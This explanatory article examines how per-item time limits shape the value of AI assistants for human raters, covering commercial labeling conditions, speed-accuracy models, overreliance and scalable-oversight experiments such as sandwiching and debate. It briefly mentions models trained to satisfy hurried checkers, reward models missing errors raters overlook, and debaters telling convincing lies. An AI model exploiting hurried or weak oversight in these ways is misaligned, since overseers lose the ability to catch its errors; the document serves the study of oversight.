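# Time limits, speed and accuracy in AI-assisted labeling

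## What does a time limit mean in AI-assisted labeling?

Data labeling means attaching human judgments to examples used to train or test a machine-learning system. The people who do this are raters, whom companies also call annotators, labelers or evaluators. A rater may sort photographs by what they show, mark a comment as abusive or harmless, or judge what an AI system has written.

People who rate AI output often compare two answers. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), each rater saw a user's question and two chatbot answers in random order, picked one or declared a tie, and then wrote a justification. Three raters judged every example, and the researchers collected 2,700 ratings across three pairs of models and three versions of the task. Other raters grade a single answer on a scale or write a critique, which describes a flaw in the answer.

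Developers train models on these judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how one OpenAI project did this. A model produced several outputs for the same input, contractors rated them, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjusted the first model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. A reward model scores many outputs that no person has looked at. If raters tend to miss errors that take five minutes to find, the reward model can therefore fail to penalize similar errors in those outputs.

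Developers also use ratings to test models, by counting how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's. These counts depend on the conditions under which raters work. When Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators more background on what the user wanted, the ranking of two models could flip, and evaluators cited style and other surface features 5 to 7 percentage points less often. The researchers varied the background information rather than the time limit, but developers also set the time limit, often with less thought.

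Labeling time is limited because human time is expensive. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe a growing trade in lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade AI answers. One supplier, Handshake, had increased its AI training revenue to nearly $1 billion a year. Fortune (2026) reported that Handshake's competitor Mercor advertises an average rate of $86 an hour and payments of about $2 million a day. At that hourly rate, a three-minute judgment costs $4.30 and a fifty-minute judgment about $72. Labeling 100,000 items would therefore cost $430,000 at three minutes each, or roughly $7.2 million at fifty. Paying more does not entirely remove the shortage of qualified people, either. McAleese and colleagues expect that even seasoned experts will soon be unable to reliably assess models' output.

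One response is to give raters an AI assistant. Assistance is anything an AI system shows a rater to help with an item, such as an answer, an explanation, a critique, a pre-filled label or a chat. Some raters also use AI without permission. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for it. The usefulness of the help depends partly on how long the rater has to read it, check it and act on it.

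### Hard cutoffs, soft timers and fixed sessions

A time limit, or per-item time budget, is the most time a rater may spend on one item. The limit is hard if the software takes whatever answer the rater has when time runs out. A sensible rater facing a hard limit enters a provisional answer early and improves it while time remains. The rater gains nothing by stopping early, and a difficult item gets no more time than an easy one. Because the limit largely fixes the time spent on each item, a useful assistant can save little of it, and its benefit has to appear as higher accuracy.

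Some commercial tools discard work that is unfinished when time runs out. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, a first-hand account of AI training work, recalls tools that timed out and passed the task to somebody else. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* contains similar accounts from Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labeling company Scale AI. One teacher there spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, could not find the other in time, and faced going unpaid for the task. A rater who could lose both the work and the pay at the deadline has reason to submit something that will pass, well before time runs out. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

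A soft timer shows raters a target time but lets them run over. Running over may reduce their pay or performance score, or have no consequence, and how raters behave depends on the penalty and how much they mind it. With the same three-minute target, one rater may take two minutes and another seven, so a researcher who uses a soft timer has to report the time raters actually took. The Outlier system combines soft and hard limits. Raters who need longer can continue at a reduced rate, and on some projects they are paid nothing if they also run out of overtime. Payment by the task can work like a soft timer even without a visible clock, because every extra minute lowers the hourly wage.

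A fixed total session limits the time for a whole batch, such as one hour for twenty items, and lets the rater decide how to divide it. The rater can then use time saved on an easy item for a hard one. AI help that saves time on the first item may therefore improve the answer to the ninth, and a researcher who looks at each item separately will miss that effect. A rater who spends too long on the early items may have to rush the last ones or leave them blank, so the order of the batch matters. Mercor caps its contractors at 40 hours a week by default, which also limits total time, but much more loosely and without restricting the time spent on each item.

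### The limits that commercial raters report

The shortest limits reported in the press applied to contractors who rated Google's chatbot, then called Bard. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarizes a 2023 report by Insider, they had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two answers. One rater spoke of "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task", and some said they had too little time to research the question and ended up guessing, especially on technical subjects.

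Drawing on interviews with six contract workers and on internal documents, Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, found deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, on topics ranging from medication doses to state laws. Under the written guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and did not need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness. Three minutes may be enough for that, but it is not enough to verify a dose of blood-pressure medicine, which some of the workers thought was their job.

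In reply, Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, that ratings do not directly affect the chatbot's output, and that it has other ways to promote accuracy. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because ratings used to train a reward model would shape later answers without directly affecting the output. Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the supplier Appen, had warned Congress that the pace of review could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He also said that an automated system flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this, and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews and that suppliers decide on hours and tasks. Appen did not respond, and Accenture, another supplier, said it does not comment on client work.

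By contrast, Toni Allen, a Google Search rater in Oklahoma, says in *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results* (2024) that Google itself assigns the time limits. Allen describes working against a timer, with a few minutes to label a result good or poor, "less time than it takes to do the job right". By then most of the results were AI-generated, and the instructions were to fact-check them by googling. Allen is a union officer, and the article is an opinion piece. It includes a company statement about who employs the raters, but the statement doesn't address how long they get.

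The same union, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 US data workers with the advocacy group TechEquity. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that more than half of the respondents who work to an "average estimated time" for each task said the estimate is often too short for accurate work. A union's respondents may be unhappier than most raters. Also, 87% of those surveyed said they regularly get tasks they lack adequate training for, so too little time is only one possible reason for a poor rating.

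Other rating work is far slower. Outlier has tasks meant to take an hour, and a language specialist told AlgorithmWatch that most of them take longer. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues could run the program and look things up in manuals, and took a median of around fifty minutes to write one critique. Time per item in rating work thus ranges from about a minute to more than an hour. These reports are good evidence of the conditions raters work under, but much weaker evidence of how many errors time limits cause, because none of them compares ratings of the same items made with and without a limit.

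### Speed, accuracy and time pressure

The usual reason to expect errors under a time limit is the speed–accuracy trade-off: on a given task, deciding faster usually means making more mistakes. For example, someone checking the bill after a dinner for ten will notice an extra zero by glancing at the total, but will need a minute to go through the lines and notice a dessert that nobody ordered. A third reading will probably find nothing, so extra time helps less and less.

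The words "on a given task" matter because easy items take less time, so the quickest answers in an ordinary work log may well be the most accurate. That pattern does not mean that hurrying helps. More time can also fail to help when the rater lacks something else. McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors missed many bugs despite the fifty minutes. They attributed this first to the brevity of the reviews, and then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and to the difficulty of the bugs.

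A time limit is different from time pressure, which means having, or feeling that one has, less time than one would choose to take. A ten-minute limit puts no pressure on a rater who needs two minutes, and a rater with no limit may still hurry to get to the next paid task. An experimenter can set the limit exactly but can only estimate the pressure, by asking raters or by measuring how long they take without a limit. If most raters finish well inside the limit, finding that it has no effect is only weak evidence that time pressure has none.

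### Four measures

Accuracy is the share of items on which the rater's answer matches the gold label, which is the answer researchers treat as correct. Gold labels often come from experts, who can be wrong. Sometimes researchers can create items with a known answer. For example, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code, so they knew in advance what a reviewer should find.

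Time per item runs from when the item appears to when the rater submits an answer. It should include time spent reading the assistant's output, or assisted labeling will look faster than it is. The median is usually safer than the mean, because one rater who takes a break with a task open can distort the mean.

The gain from assistance is accuracy with assistance minus accuracy without it, under the same time limit. If raters given three minutes get 60% of items right alone and 70% right with an assistant, the gain is 10 percentage points. Comparing assisted raters who had ten minutes with unaided raters who had three would mix the effect of the assistant with the effect of the extra time.

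Overreliance means accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong, measured as a share of the cases where it is wrong. Two raters can be equally accurate and differ in overreliance. In an invented example, both answer ten yes-or-no questions with help from the same assistant, which is right on seven and wrong on three. Rater A accepts every answer, while Rater B overrules all three wrong answers and three of the right ones. Both get seven questions right, but Rater A's overreliance is 100% and Rater B's is 0%.

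| | Right answers accepted | Right answers overruled | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers overruled | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Rater B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 3 (0%) |

Both raters score 70%, and if both would have scored 60% alone, both gain 10 percentage points. But their scores would differ with a worse assistant. Suppose it is wrong on five questions out of ten and neither rater changes habits. Rater A drops to five correct answers. Rater B still catches every wrong answer, wrongly overrules about two of the five right ones, and gets about eight correct.

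Overreliance is also harder to measure than accuracy, because only the items the assistant gets wrong count toward it. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, a hundred items contain ten wrong answers, and one careless click on any of those ten moves the result by ten percentage points. To get a steadier estimate, researchers need to use many more items or plant wrong answers.

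## How does the length of the limit change what assistance is worth?

When a rater has one minute instead of fifteen, an assistant can help more because the rater does worse alone, but the rater also has less time to notice when the assistant is wrong. A small model shows how these effects combine.

### How accuracy rises with time

When people get more time for a simple decision, their accuracy typically stays at chance for a moment, rises steeply and then levels off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews a century of such experiments and calls the usual curve an "exponential approach to a limit". The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren described it in 1977, and *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives his equation as:

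d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that

Here t is time, and d′ measures how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart, with 0 meaning guesswork. δ is the delay before the person knows anything useful, the speed at which d′ then rises depends on β, and λ is the ceiling on d′. According to Heitz, the leading explanation is that people sample noisy evidence until they have enough to answer. If they stop early, the noise has had less chance to average out.

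Farashahi, Ting and colleagues (2018) asked people which of two colors was more common in a patch of dots, with hard deadlines from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds (*Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*). People were right about 62% of the time at the shortest deadline, and accuracy leveled off near 78% with deadlines longer than about 2.5 seconds. Rating a chatbot's answer takes minutes and involves reading, so these numbers do not apply to it, but accuracy may rise and level off in the same way. Researchers have also fitted this kind of curve to scores on cognitive tests, as *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* describes.

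### A worked illustration

The numbers in this model are invented, and serve only to show how the parts fit together. A rater has to decide which of two answers is correct. Guessing gives 50%, and with unlimited time the rater would reach 95%. After T minutes alone, the rater's accuracy is:

0.5 + 0.45(1 − e^(−T/4))

The 4 in the formula determines how quickly accuracy rises. After four minutes, the rater has covered about 63% of the distance from chance to the ceiling. To keep the arithmetic simple, the formula leaves out the initial delay and applies the curve directly to the percentage of correct answers.

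Now add an assistant that is right 75% of the time. The rater takes half a minute to read its advice and spends the remaining time checking it. When the advice is wrong, the rater catches and fixes it with probability:

q(T) = 0.8(1 − e^(−(T − 0.5)/2))

The 2 makes checking twice as fast as solving the problem from scratch. The 0.8 means that a fifth of the wrong advice would fool the rater however long they looked. Suppose for now that the rater never rejects right advice. Accuracy with assistance is then the share of items the AI gets right, plus the share it gets wrong and the rater repairs:

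0.75 + 0.25q(T)

Published models have a similar form. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) multiplies the chance of detecting an error by the chance that the worker then does the task correctly. The second factor matters for open-ended work, where knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one, as it would on a two-choice question.

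With a one-minute limit, the rater has half a minute left for checking. That makes q about 0.18, so assisted accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.18, or roughly 79%. The table gives the results for three limits, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Time limit | Rater alone | AI alone | Rater with AI | Gain over rater alone | Gain over AI alone | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
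| 1 minute | 60% | 75% | 79% | 19 points | 4 points | 82% |
| 4 minutes | 78% | 75% | 92% | 13 points | 17 points | 34% |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 75% | 95% | 1 point | 20 points | 20% |

The gain from assistance is largest when the rater checks the advice least. It peaks at almost 20 points with a limit of just over half a minute, when the rater has read the advice but accepts 99% of wrong advice. Nearly all of that gain comes from replacing a near-guess with an answer that is right three times in four.

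As the time limit grows, assistance adds less accuracy but saves more time at equal accuracy. A rater working alone would need a little over four minutes to match the assisted rater's accuracy at one minute, about ten minutes to match it at four, and about thirty-two to match it at fifteen. The time saved therefore grows from about three minutes to seventeen. The seventeen-minute saving matters little in practice, since it reflects how slowly anyone gains the final percentage point near the ceiling. Still, two researchers studying the same assistant could disagree about whether longer limits make it more useful, simply because one measures accuracy and the other measures time.

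### What the AI adds and what the human adds

A developer needs the gain over the rater alone to decide whether to give raters an assistant, and the gain over the AI alone to decide whether to keep paying raters. In the illustration, the gain over the AI alone is only 4 points at one minute. Raters whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes can do much better with the assistant than without it and still catch few of those mistakes.

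In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave lay raters questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had reported low confidence. They showed the raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which was 0.6 points higher than the model's accuracy alone (37.7%). On a test set of 122 questions, that difference is less than one question. The raters improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was too small to rule out chance.

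The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it cannot show that more time would have helped these raters catch errors. It does show why every comparison should include the AI's accuracy on its own, since without that figure a ten-point improvement would look like successful teamwork.

### Changing the assumptions

The pattern in the illustration depends more on some assumptions than on others. Each row below changes one part of the model and gives the resulting gain over the rater alone, in percentage points.

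| Assumption changed | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 13 | 1 |
| Rater wrongly rejects 5% of right advice | 16 | 9 | −3 |
| Checking is as slow as solving | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| AI is right only 60% of the time | 7 | 8 | −2 |
| Rater lacks the necessary knowledge | 24 | 23 | 20 |

Overruling the AI when it is right does the most harm, relative to the gain from its assistance, when raters have plenty of time. The gain disappears if a rater overrules just 1.4% of the AI's correct answers with a fifteen-minute limit, compared with 26% with a one-minute limit. A hurried rater who accepts nearly everything also rarely makes this mistake, while a rater with more time may talk themselves out of a correct answer that they would have reached alone.

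If checking takes as long as solving, the gain from assistance at one minute barely changes, because so little of it came from checking. At four minutes, however, the rater accepts 53% of the wrong advice instead of 34%. Making advice easier to check, say by linking a claim to the sentence that supports it, should therefore help most at intermediate limits. At one minute the rater has no time to follow the link, and at fifteen minutes the rater would probably have found the sentence anyway.

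The AI's accuracy matters most when the rater is hurried. An AI that is right 60% of the time is no more accurate than a rater working alone for one minute, so accepting its advice unchecked gains nothing at that limit. With such an AI, the gain peaks between two and three minutes, when the rater has had time to correct some of the errors. Assistance is therefore worth most under the tightest limit only when the AI is clearly more accurate than a hurried rater.

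Half a minute is also an optimistic reading time for some kinds of help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that every form of assistance increased the time raters spent on each fact-checking task, and that raters took longest when given only a page of search results. If the advice in the illustration took three minutes to read, a rater with a four-minute limit would have one minute left for checking, and the gain would drop from 13 points to 4.

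The model also treats a limit purely as a loss of minutes, but Farashahi and colleagues found that people were less accurate under a tighter deadline even when their decisions took the same time. In most conditions, accuracy also fell as people came close to the cutoff. Pressure could therefore lower both the assisted and the unassisted scores at one minute, and we can't tell from the model which would fall further. Finding out requires experiments with real assistants, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a timer can change which form of assistance works best.

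### Lacking time and lacking knowledge

The last row of the table describes a different kind of rater. A rater who lacks time would reach the right answer with more minutes, but one who lacks knowledge would not. In the formula, a lack of time puts the rater low on the curve, while a lack of knowledge lowers the ceiling.

An experiment by Heitz and Engle, which Heitz describes, shows why a test with one short deadline cannot distinguish being slower at a task from being worse at it. People had to identify the middle letter in a string while ignoring the letters around it, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder strings, accuracy rose more slowly as deadlines lengthened for people with low working-memory capacity than for people with high capacity, but both groups appeared to reach the same maximum. Someone who tested them only at an intermediate deadline could have concluded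 that the low-capacity group was worse at the task, when it was actually slower.

In the knowledge row, the rater's ceiling drops from 95% to 60%, and the rater can catch at most 20% of the wrong advice. This could be someone without a medical background choosing between two diagnoses. The gain from assistance hardly shrinks as the limit grows, because the rater never becomes as accurate as the AI. Overreliance hardly improves either, with the rater accepting 96% of the wrong advice at one minute and 80% at fifteen. Paying for fourteen more minutes per item would waste almost all the money.

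This rater needs more expertise, or assistance that supplies the missing fact in a form the rater can confirm. Whether a rater lacks knowledge or time also depends on what the rater is allowed to use. For example, some of OpenAI's code reviewers had trouble with an unfamiliar Python library. A reviewer without a manual lacks knowledge, but if a manual is available, part of the problem is a lack of time, because the reviewer could learn some of the library in a free afternoon.

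Xu and colleagues used tasks on both sides of the boundary. QuALITY contains questions about long texts, so a lay reader with enough time can find the evidence, while GPQA Diamond contains expert-level science questions. Breaking questions into smaller parts and sending people the parts on which the AI was unsure raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY and lowered it by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond. One would expect this if people can handle small reading tasks but still can't do physics when it is split into small parts. However, the same method raised accuracy by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, another test of expert knowledge. Each figure is based on a few dozen questions at most, so the comparison is suggestive but does not test the distinction.

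Before buying an assistant, a developer could cheaply test whether raters are short of time by giving a few of them several times the usual limit, with no AI. If their accuracy keeps rising, they were short of time. If it stays flat, a longer limit will not fix the labels, and neither will an assistant whose answers the raters can't judge.

### Why raters stop checking early

So far the rater has used every available minute. Many real raters stop sooner, especially when they are paid by the task. According to the cost–benefit account of reliance, this is a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the expected gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it.

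The main evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across five studies, 731 participants worked on mazes with four possible exits, helped by a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could catch the error by following the route, without solving the maze.

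When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong answers more often on medium mazes than on easy ones. Showing the route as a line made no clear difference on either, although the researchers had predicted that it would help on medium mazes. The line did reduce overreliance on the hardest mazes, where following it saved the most work. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow, and people who got them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line. In one version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it.

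These results fit the idea that people check when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task. They also fit a simpler explanation, that everyone tries to check and more people fail when the directions are confusing. But in the bonus study, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The larger bonus didn't make the mazes easier, so at least some of the overreliance must have come from people choosing not to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not vary a time limit, though, and few labeling errors are as obvious as a maze path that crosses a wall.

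A rational rater may even accept advice that they know is worse than their own work would be. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives this from a model in which people would rather avoid the effort of solving a task. They keep the AI's answer unless the improvement is worth more to them than the effort, and this bias disappears only if they don't mind the effort at all. In the illustration, working alone for fifteen minutes instead of accepting the AI's answer raises accuracy from 75% to 94%. If a wrong answer costs the rater $5, those 19 points are worth 95 cents, which few people would spend fifteen minutes to earn.

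Lijo derives the checking time that minimizes total time, including the time somebody later spends cleaning up missed errors. It is κ × ln(p × c/κ), where p is the AI's error rate, c is how many more minutes a missed error takes than a caught one, and κ is again the average time needed to find an error. If the result is negative, checking isn't worthwhile. In the illustration, the error rate is 25% and the average search takes two minutes. If we ignore errors that no amount of checking would reveal, the rater should check for about four minutes when a missed error adds an extra hour, and should not check when it adds eight extra minutes or less.

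The developer may lose the hour, while the rater runs only a small risk of having a task rejected. It can therefore be sensible for the developer to want four minutes of checking and for the rater to do none. Raising the limit from five minutes to fifteen would not change either decision. In a fixed session, however, each minute of checking leaves less time for other tasks, and under a soft timer it can add to the penalty.

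The same formula suggests that a better AI may save time without making the labels more accurate. If the error rate fell from 25% to 10%, the rater in the hour-long example would check for about two minutes instead of four, and about 3.3% of finished items would contain an error in both cases. Lijo shows that this holds generally for a rater who knows the AI's error rate, until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. The exact result depends on the exponential search curve, and with other curves the share of missed errors changes somewhat.

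Advice can also make the final answer worse by discouraging people from doing their own work. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that this is possible in theory when advice arrives before a person's own effortful inquiry. In the illustration, a rater with a fifteen-minute limit reads the advice, checks it for a minute and a half and stops. The rater saves thirteen minutes but will be right about 86% of the time, compared with 94% after fifteen minutes alone. Whether the time saved justifies the lost accuracy depends on what the label is for, but an experimenter who records only accuracy will report that the assistant did harm.

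A hard time limit can stop workers from doing a task by hand when that would be the better choice. In their main example, Huang and colleagues assume that a worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. Some workers who are poor at checking AI output do better by hand, so they work that way. Under a tight time budget, some of them can no longer finish by hand and instead submit the AI's less accurate answer unchecked. This result is a calculation with chosen parameters, but experimenters can test its specific prediction that a short limit will raise overreliance most among people who are worst at spotting the AI's mistakes.

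Raters who stop checking also lose their best source of information about the assistant. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn the truth about an AI's answer only when they verify it. Unchecked answers leave them with a noisier and more optimistic impression. Lijo tested the effect of too much optimism on an AI model reviewing short financial briefs. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Human raters may react less sharply, but someone limited to one minute per item all week has had little chance to learn the true rate.

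## Can an AI assistant help people who have no time to read the source?

Someone with five minutes to answer a question about a long document cannot read it all, but may have time to check a paragraph that an assistant picks out. Researchers have tested this mostly with short stories, and few set out to study time pressure. Most wanted to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and a time limit was a convenient way to ensure that the people knew less than the AI.

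### Using a clock to create non-experts

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. The less capable group must get expert-quality work from the model without help from the experts, whose judgments are used only to score the result. In Cotra's examples, people who can't program oversee a model that writes code, and people who know very little economics or physics oversee one that answers questions in those fields. The aim is to practice for a time when no human expert can check a model's work. While experts still can, researchers can find out afterwards which of the non-experts' confident judgments were wrong.

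Finding the right experts and non-experts is expensive. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggested an easy way to get non-experts by giving people who could do the task too little time to do it. Similar people with enough time can then provide the gold labels, and researchers can make the task harder by shortening the time limit.

Limiting people's time to read the source is a less demanding test of oversight, because people who lack only time can usually recognize the right paragraph once they see it.

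Most of the experiments below use QuALITY, the reading dataset that Xu and colleagues also used. Most of its texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, each with around 20 multiple-choice questions. Pang and colleagues, who released it in 2022, used a time limit to identify the hard questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that five people answered each question with only 45 seconds of access to the story, and several others answered it with no limit. The "hard" subset contains the questions that most of the people with the time limit got wrong. People without a limit got 89% of these questions right.

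The hard subset consists of questions that hurried people are known to get wrong, so an assistant may help less on an ordinary mix of questions. Researchers have still reused the stories for years, and Wen and colleagues (2024) used them to study models trained to satisfy hurried checkers.

### Five minutes with a 5,000-word story

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early proof of concept for sandwiching. Participants had at most five minutes to answer each question about a story that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could chat with an assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter language model, which had the whole story in its context, and they could scroll through the story themselves. The instructions told them not to read it from start to finish and warned that the assistant on its own would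 get "less than three quarters right".

Five people answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Another five did the same, with no time limit, on questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for students and professionals. In each group, one person did far better than the rest when working alone. Bowman and colleagues left these two out, so the human results come from four participants per task.

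| Accuracy | Stories, 5-minute limit | Exam questions, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| One person with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Published estimate for untimed readers or experts | 93.5% | 90.0% |

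On the stories, the assistant raised the average person's accuracy by 28 points. Accepting the model's best answers unchecked would have raised it by 18 points, and combining person and model added the other 10. To get those best answers, the researchers had the model reason through each question 20 times and kept the reasoning that a second model rated highest. When simply asked for an answer, the model got 59.2%, so participants were far more accurate than if they had asked once and believed the reply. Their advantage over the model's best answers is less certain, because with 100 questions, chance alone could move a score of 76.8% by up to about eight points in either direction.

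The gain on the exam questions was only 18 points. It was larger on the stories because unaided people were further behind the model there, and the time limit helped to put them behind, as it would in the worked illustration. A person with the model beat the best model alone by almost the same margin on both tasks, 9.9 points on the stories and 9.8 on the exams, so the time limit did not obviously affect how much people could improve on what the model did alone.

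Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers in a vote that gave confident answers more weight. On the stories, voting barely helped people working alone but added nine points when they had the assistant. On the exams, it added nine points for people working alone and fewer than three with the assistant. With only four people per task, any explanation is a guess. Perhaps hurried readers had little to pool until they found different parts of a story in their separate chats. On the exams, people already knew different things, and sharing an assistant may have led them to make the same mistakes.

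The vote also produced some confident errors. It reached maximum confidence on 89 of the 100 story questions, and 88% of those answers were right. A developer who rechecked only the labels with lower confidence would have kept about 11 wrong ones.

### Checking quotes instead of questioning the assistant

Participants mostly used the assistant to search the story. They asked a question, asked for a quote containing the answer, and then checked that the quote was in the text. One called this the most reliable strategy. When the assistant paraphrased, participants searched the story for a distinctive term from the paraphrase, such as "radium gun", and read the lines around it. Once they had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question. For example, one participant recommended asking why a character was not at a party rather than whether he was there.

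A real quote can still fail to support the answer. In one conversation that Bowman and colleagues published, a participant asked what a space patrol captain had lost by spending a night in a pleasure chamber, and requested the relevant excerpt. The assistant replied that the night had distracted him from his duties and allowed a pirate named Koerber to escape. It then quoted two paragraphs about a letter and a dancer that didn't mention Koerber. The participant had to ask another question about what happened after the escape.

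Questions of interpretation were harder than questions of fact. When asked for a story's message, the assistant tended to invent things or rely on weak evidence. A rater also can't settle such a question by finding one sentence in the story.

On the exams, participants asked the assistant about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question. They reset the conversation between options because the assistant tended not to contradict its earlier replies. Inconsistent replies showed them where the assistant was uncertain. Participants averaged 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets per exam question, compared with 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets per story question.

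Bowman and colleagues think the time limit explains much of this difference. It probably explains some of it, since four separate conversations are hard to fit into five minutes. But people working on the stories also had less need to cross-examine the assistant, because they could check its claims against the text. People working on the exams could not search the web and had little to go on except the assistant's consistency. Either explanation would lead to fewer resets on the stories, so we cannot tell from the counts how much each contributed.

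### How much depended on the five-minute limit?

Bowman and colleagues never varied the time limit, so they did not measure how the gain changes with it. In published results, untimed readers get 93.5% right on their own, so an assistant could add at most 6.5 points to their score, compared with the 28 points that participants gained at five minutes. The gain must therefore shrink somewhere between five minutes and a full reading. This comparison mixes different people and questions, but the gap is wide. There is no similar score for limits shorter than five minutes, where the time it takes to type questions and read replies might cancel most of the benefit.

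The excluded reader shows how much the effect of a time limit depends on the person. With five minutes and no help, this participant got 89% right, while the other four averaged 48.6%. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but concluded from their other dealings with the participant that this was an unusually talented speed-reader. Excluding such a person makes sense in a sandwiching experiment, which needs non-experts, but less sense for a developer who wants to know how much an assistant would help a whole workforce. If the assistant had left the fast reader's score unchanged, the average gain across all five people would have been about 23 points instead of 28.

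Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which raters cannot do when they label new data. This feedback could have taught them when to trust the assistant. But their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points from the first half of the assisted work to the second, averaged over the two tasks. Either they learned little from the feedback, or they learned most of what it could teach them in the first few questions.

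Everyone worked with the assistant first and then alone. As Bowman and colleagues point out, any benefit from practice would have raised the unassisted scores and made the gain from the assistant look smaller. But the order could also have made the gain look larger. People had spent a hundred questions asking for quotes, so they had practiced little skimming, and because their pay did not depend on correct answers, they may have put less effort into the half without the assistant.

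Even with a 28-point gain, a five-minute chat is not a good way to label these stories. At five minutes each, 20 questions take 100 minutes. A person who spent the first 30 minutes reading the story would have 70 left for the questions, and would probably get more of them right. The result is more relevant to documents with only one or two questions each, because the reading time can't be spread over 20 answers.

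### Debates about the same stories

An assistant can also present both sides. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's false claims, which works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. The early experiments used human writers in place of the AI systems.

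In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotes. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds with the full story to choose between the two answers. The workers rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotes, and the story with the quotes and arguments.

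Workers were faster and more accurate with the quotes. Across three types of question, accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone and 72% to 74% with the quotes, and the median time fell from 69 seconds to 54. When workers also saw the arguments, their accuracy was 68% to 72% and their median time was 57 seconds, so the arguments took a little longer to read and gave no clear benefit.

Ninety seconds may have been too short to weigh two arguments. Some pilot workers complained of too little time when the limit was 60 seconds, so Parrish and colleagues tried 60, 90 and 120 seconds in the pilot. They found that the limit made almost no difference to accuracy, but acknowledge that even 120 seconds may have been too short.

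Another possible explanation is the pay. Workers received 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a correct answer. Counting only the time on the clock, a worker who spent 57 seconds per task and got 70% right earned about $27 an hour. One who used all 90 seconds and got every answer right would have earned $22. If more tasks were available, workers could earn more by hurrying, so they had little reason to use a longer limit.

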